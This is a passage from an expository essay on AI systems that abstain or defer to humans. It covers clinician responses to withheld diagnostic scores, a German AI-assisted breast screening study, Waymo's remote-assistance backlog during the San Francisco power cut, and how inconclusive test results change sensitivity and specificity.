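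The figures below cover only the conditions on which the program was wrong or withheld its score.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Program shows its wrong score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Program defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had caused. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, the same share as when the program gave wrong scores. They had all ticked a box to confirm that the program "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Many still seem to have taken a missing pneumonia score as a hint that there was no pneumonia, especially when the program gave a score for heart failure. This is a little like the rule "brake only if confirmed" in the crossing example, which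 turns U into F.

Jabbour and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because Bondi's program withheld either everything about an image or nothing, whereas the clinicians saw some scores and not others. The clinicians also all did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for part of the change. Their program withheld its wrong scores because the researchers knew the right answers, which no real confidence score could match. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. That suggests practice helps, although the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

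### Breast screening with an untagged middle

A much larger test took place in German breast screening, where radiologists saw the program's answers on easy cases and nothing on the rest. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the women's images.

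The software computed a score for each examination and compared it with two thresholds. It tagged the 56.7% with the lowest scores as "normal". For the 1.5% with the highest scores it prepared an alert, called the safety net, which appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious. It abstained on the remaining 42% or so, giving no tag or alert. Radiologists could read every examination, so when the software abstained they had the same work as they would have had without it.

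After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. Nobody knows yet how many cancers there were among the 1,156 cases in which they rejected the alert.

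The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose whether to use the software's viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the normal examinations in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the new viewer lacked some features. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the software group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group, which had a larger share of difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for which radiologists read the images, but such corrections can miss other differences. A Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women, and divided the work between software and radiologists differently, had a similar result. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported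 mammography screening* that radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with the software and 73.8% without it.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. Spending less time on the normal ones is reasonable if the tag is reliable. The study found 45 cancers among all 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or one in about 5,800. But radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, while those who worked without the viewer found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small, and radiologists may have moved suspicious-looking cases to the old viewer, so the gap could come from chance or selection. It could also come from people looking less carefully when they saw a "normal" tag. In that case, the labels used to judge whether the software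 is right on accepted inputs would depend partly on the software's own output.

### The San Francisco power cut

Radiologists can read the untagged images the next morning, but a car that stops to get a person's decision has to wait in the road. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and sometimes ask a member of staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in these requests produced a backlog.

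Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It did not report the number of requests or how long staff took to answer them, but it did report 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others had to fetch the rest. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams.

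Only 829 cars made the 1,593 stops, about two each, but some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. For example, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis".

San Francisco counted the delays that Waymo did not publish. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. A bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves, but the city's records show at least four.

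An illustrative calculation shows how doubling the rate of requests can produce such delays. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If they were shared out evenly, the roughly 800 cars in the blackout would have had about 20. Suppose that each request takes an operator one minute and that each car normally makes one request every 50 minutes of driving. The 800 cars then make 16 requests a minute, and the operators can answer 20. If dark signals make each car ask every 25 minutes instead, 32 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows.

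The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car asks nothing further. It settles when the cars that are still moving ask exactly as often as the staff can answer. With $N$ cars, $C$ answers a minute and $T$ minutes of driving between one answer and the next request, the average wait is then about

$$\frac{N}{C} - T \text{ minutes},$$

provided that this is well above the time it takes to answer.

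| Driving time between requests | Staff | Wait for an answer | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 20 | about 1 minute | under 20 |
| 25 minutes | 20 | 15 minutes | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 30 minutes | 600 |
| 25 minutes | 40 | about 1 minute | about 30 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 10 minutes | 400 |

In this calculation, doubling the number of requests per car raises the wait from one minute to fifteen and leaves more than a third of the cars stopped. Doubling the staff would fix that, but it would not be enough if requests rose fivefold. The true figures could be quite different, especially since Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of operators to cars on the road. The calculation also assumes that a car can drive off as soon as it has its answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped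 cars were blocking one another. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first, which a system that treats each car separately would not do. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

In Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the penalty for asking depends on the input. Here it also depends on how many other cars are asking at once. A confirmation that takes ten seconds may be worth having even if it hardly ever changes what the car does. A fifteen-minute wait in a traffic lane with an ambulance behind is worthwhile only if the car's own judgement is very poor. The car could therefore require less confidence to act alone as the queue grows. In its post, Waymo says it set up the confirmations out of caution in its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety whom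 Fortune (2025) interviewed, called the result an "operational management failure" and not a software failure.

Most of Waymo's changes reduce the demand for staff. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests for help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management told a hearing in March that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alarm. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo gave no figure for additional staff. Since 1 July 2026,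 California law has required companies like Waymo to run a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

Cars that no longer send requests to staff lose whatever protection the staff provided. The amount of protection depends on how often an operator refused a crossing that the car would otherwise have made, and neither the post nor the filing gives that number. The count of 7,000 crossed signals doesn't provide it either, because it doesn't show how many requests the cars made, how many of those were refused, or how many cars never got across.

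### Counting the cases without an answer

Medical researchers have had to settle how to count such cases, because many tests sometimes give no result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that analyzes photographs of both eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The software gives one of three outputs: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or insufficient image quality. If the image quality is insufficient, the operator can retake the photographs, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary.

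The software gave a diagnosis for 819 of 852 people, or 96.1%, and the trial reported that share alongside the software's accuracy. The other 33 go in a third row. The number of them who had the disease is an estimate based on the assumption that it was as common among them as among the 819.

| Output | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 65 |
| No more than mild disease | 25 | 556 |
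| Insufficient image quality | 8 (assumed) | 25 (assumed) |

Doctors judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both depend on what happens to the inconclusive results.

| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
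| Count each one as an error | 173/206 = 84.0% | 556/646 = 86.1% |
| Count each one as a referral to an eye doctor | 181/206 = 87.9% | 556/646 = 86.1% |

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) argued for the second treatment in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*. A 3×2 table has a third row for inconclusive results, like the table above. They counted an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not. They applied this rule to studies that used CT scans to find narrowed heart arteries, but only 26 of the 120 studies they collected had published enough to fill in the third row. In those 26, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when inconclusive scans were left out and 92.7% when they were counted, so the share of sick patients whom the scan failed to identify rose from 1.8% to 7.3%.

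Their rule is deliberately harsh. It suits a scan that the doctor cannot repeat or replace, but a person whose eye photographs are too poor will, if all goes well, see an eye doctor. The third treatment is fairer for such a person, but it is correct only if the referral takes place and the eye doctor makes no mistakes. A maker who leaves out the inconclusive cases doesn't have to assume either of these things, and gets the best specificity of the three treatments.

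Leaving refused cases out also rewards a maker for refusing difficult patients. Suppose a test detects 90 of 100 sick people, and its maker then adds a strict quality check that refuses 20 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 the test would have missed. The test now detects 78 of the remaining 80, so its sensitivity on the cases it answers rises from 90% to 97.5%. Selective risk is uninformative without coverage for the same reason.

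Whether more sick people get treatment depends on how the clinicians handle the other 20. If they did as well as Jabbour's clinicians working without a program, who treated 69% of the conditions that needed it, they would treat about 14 of the 20, and the total would rise from 90 to 92. If they responded to the refusal as Jabbour's clinicians did to "the model defers to you", they would treat 11 or 12, and the total would stay at about 90.
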